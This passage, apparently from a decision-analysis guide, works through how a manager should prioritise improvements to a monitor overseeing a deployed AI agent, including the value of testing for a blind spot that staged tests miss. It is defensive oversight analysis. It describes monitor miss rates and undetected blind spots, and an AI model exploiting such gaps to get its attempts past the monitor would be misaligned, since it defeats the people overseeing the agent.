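A ranking can be wrong when an error affects one option more than another. Suppose the manager can make only one of two improvements. The first would stop 80% of the monitor's misses on familiar kinds of attempt, and the second would stop 60% of its misses on unfamiliar kinds. If unfamiliar attempts account for 20% of the misses, the first improvement removes 64% of all misses and the second removes 12%. If they account for 80%, the first removes 16% and the second 48%. The order changes at about 57%, so the experts only have to judge whether the unfamiliar share is above or below that, which is much easier than estimating the miss probability. The manager can use the ranking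 to choose which improvement to make first, but not to decide whether the agent will then be safe enough to deploy.

**The value of further testing** depends on whether a result could change the decision. Suppose the monitor's true miss probability is 0.01%, or 1% if it has a blind spot that the 3,000 staged tests couldn't reveal. The second layer would prevent $36,000 of damage a year in the first case and $3.6 million in the second. Before deciding on the layer, the manager could pay for a new kind of test that has an 80% chance of exposing a blind spot if one exists and never gives a false alarm.

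If he thinks there is a 10% chance of a blind spot, the layer's average benefit is $392,400, so without the test he would buy it and expect to gain $92,400 a year. With the test, he would buy the layer only if the test found something. There is an 8% chance of that, and the layer would then save $3.3 million more than it costs, so his expected gain is $264,000. The test is therefore worth the difference, about $172,000, in the first year.

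| Chance of a blind spot | Buy the layer without testing? | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | $132,000 |
| 10% | Yes | $172,000 |
| 20% | Yes | $79,000 |

Experts whose estimates of the blind spot's probability differ by a factor of four would give the manager conflicting advice about the second layer. But if the test for the blind spot costs $50,000, they should all tell him to run it before deciding. Another 3,000 tests of the old kind would be worth nothing to him, because they would come out clean whether or not the blind spot was there.
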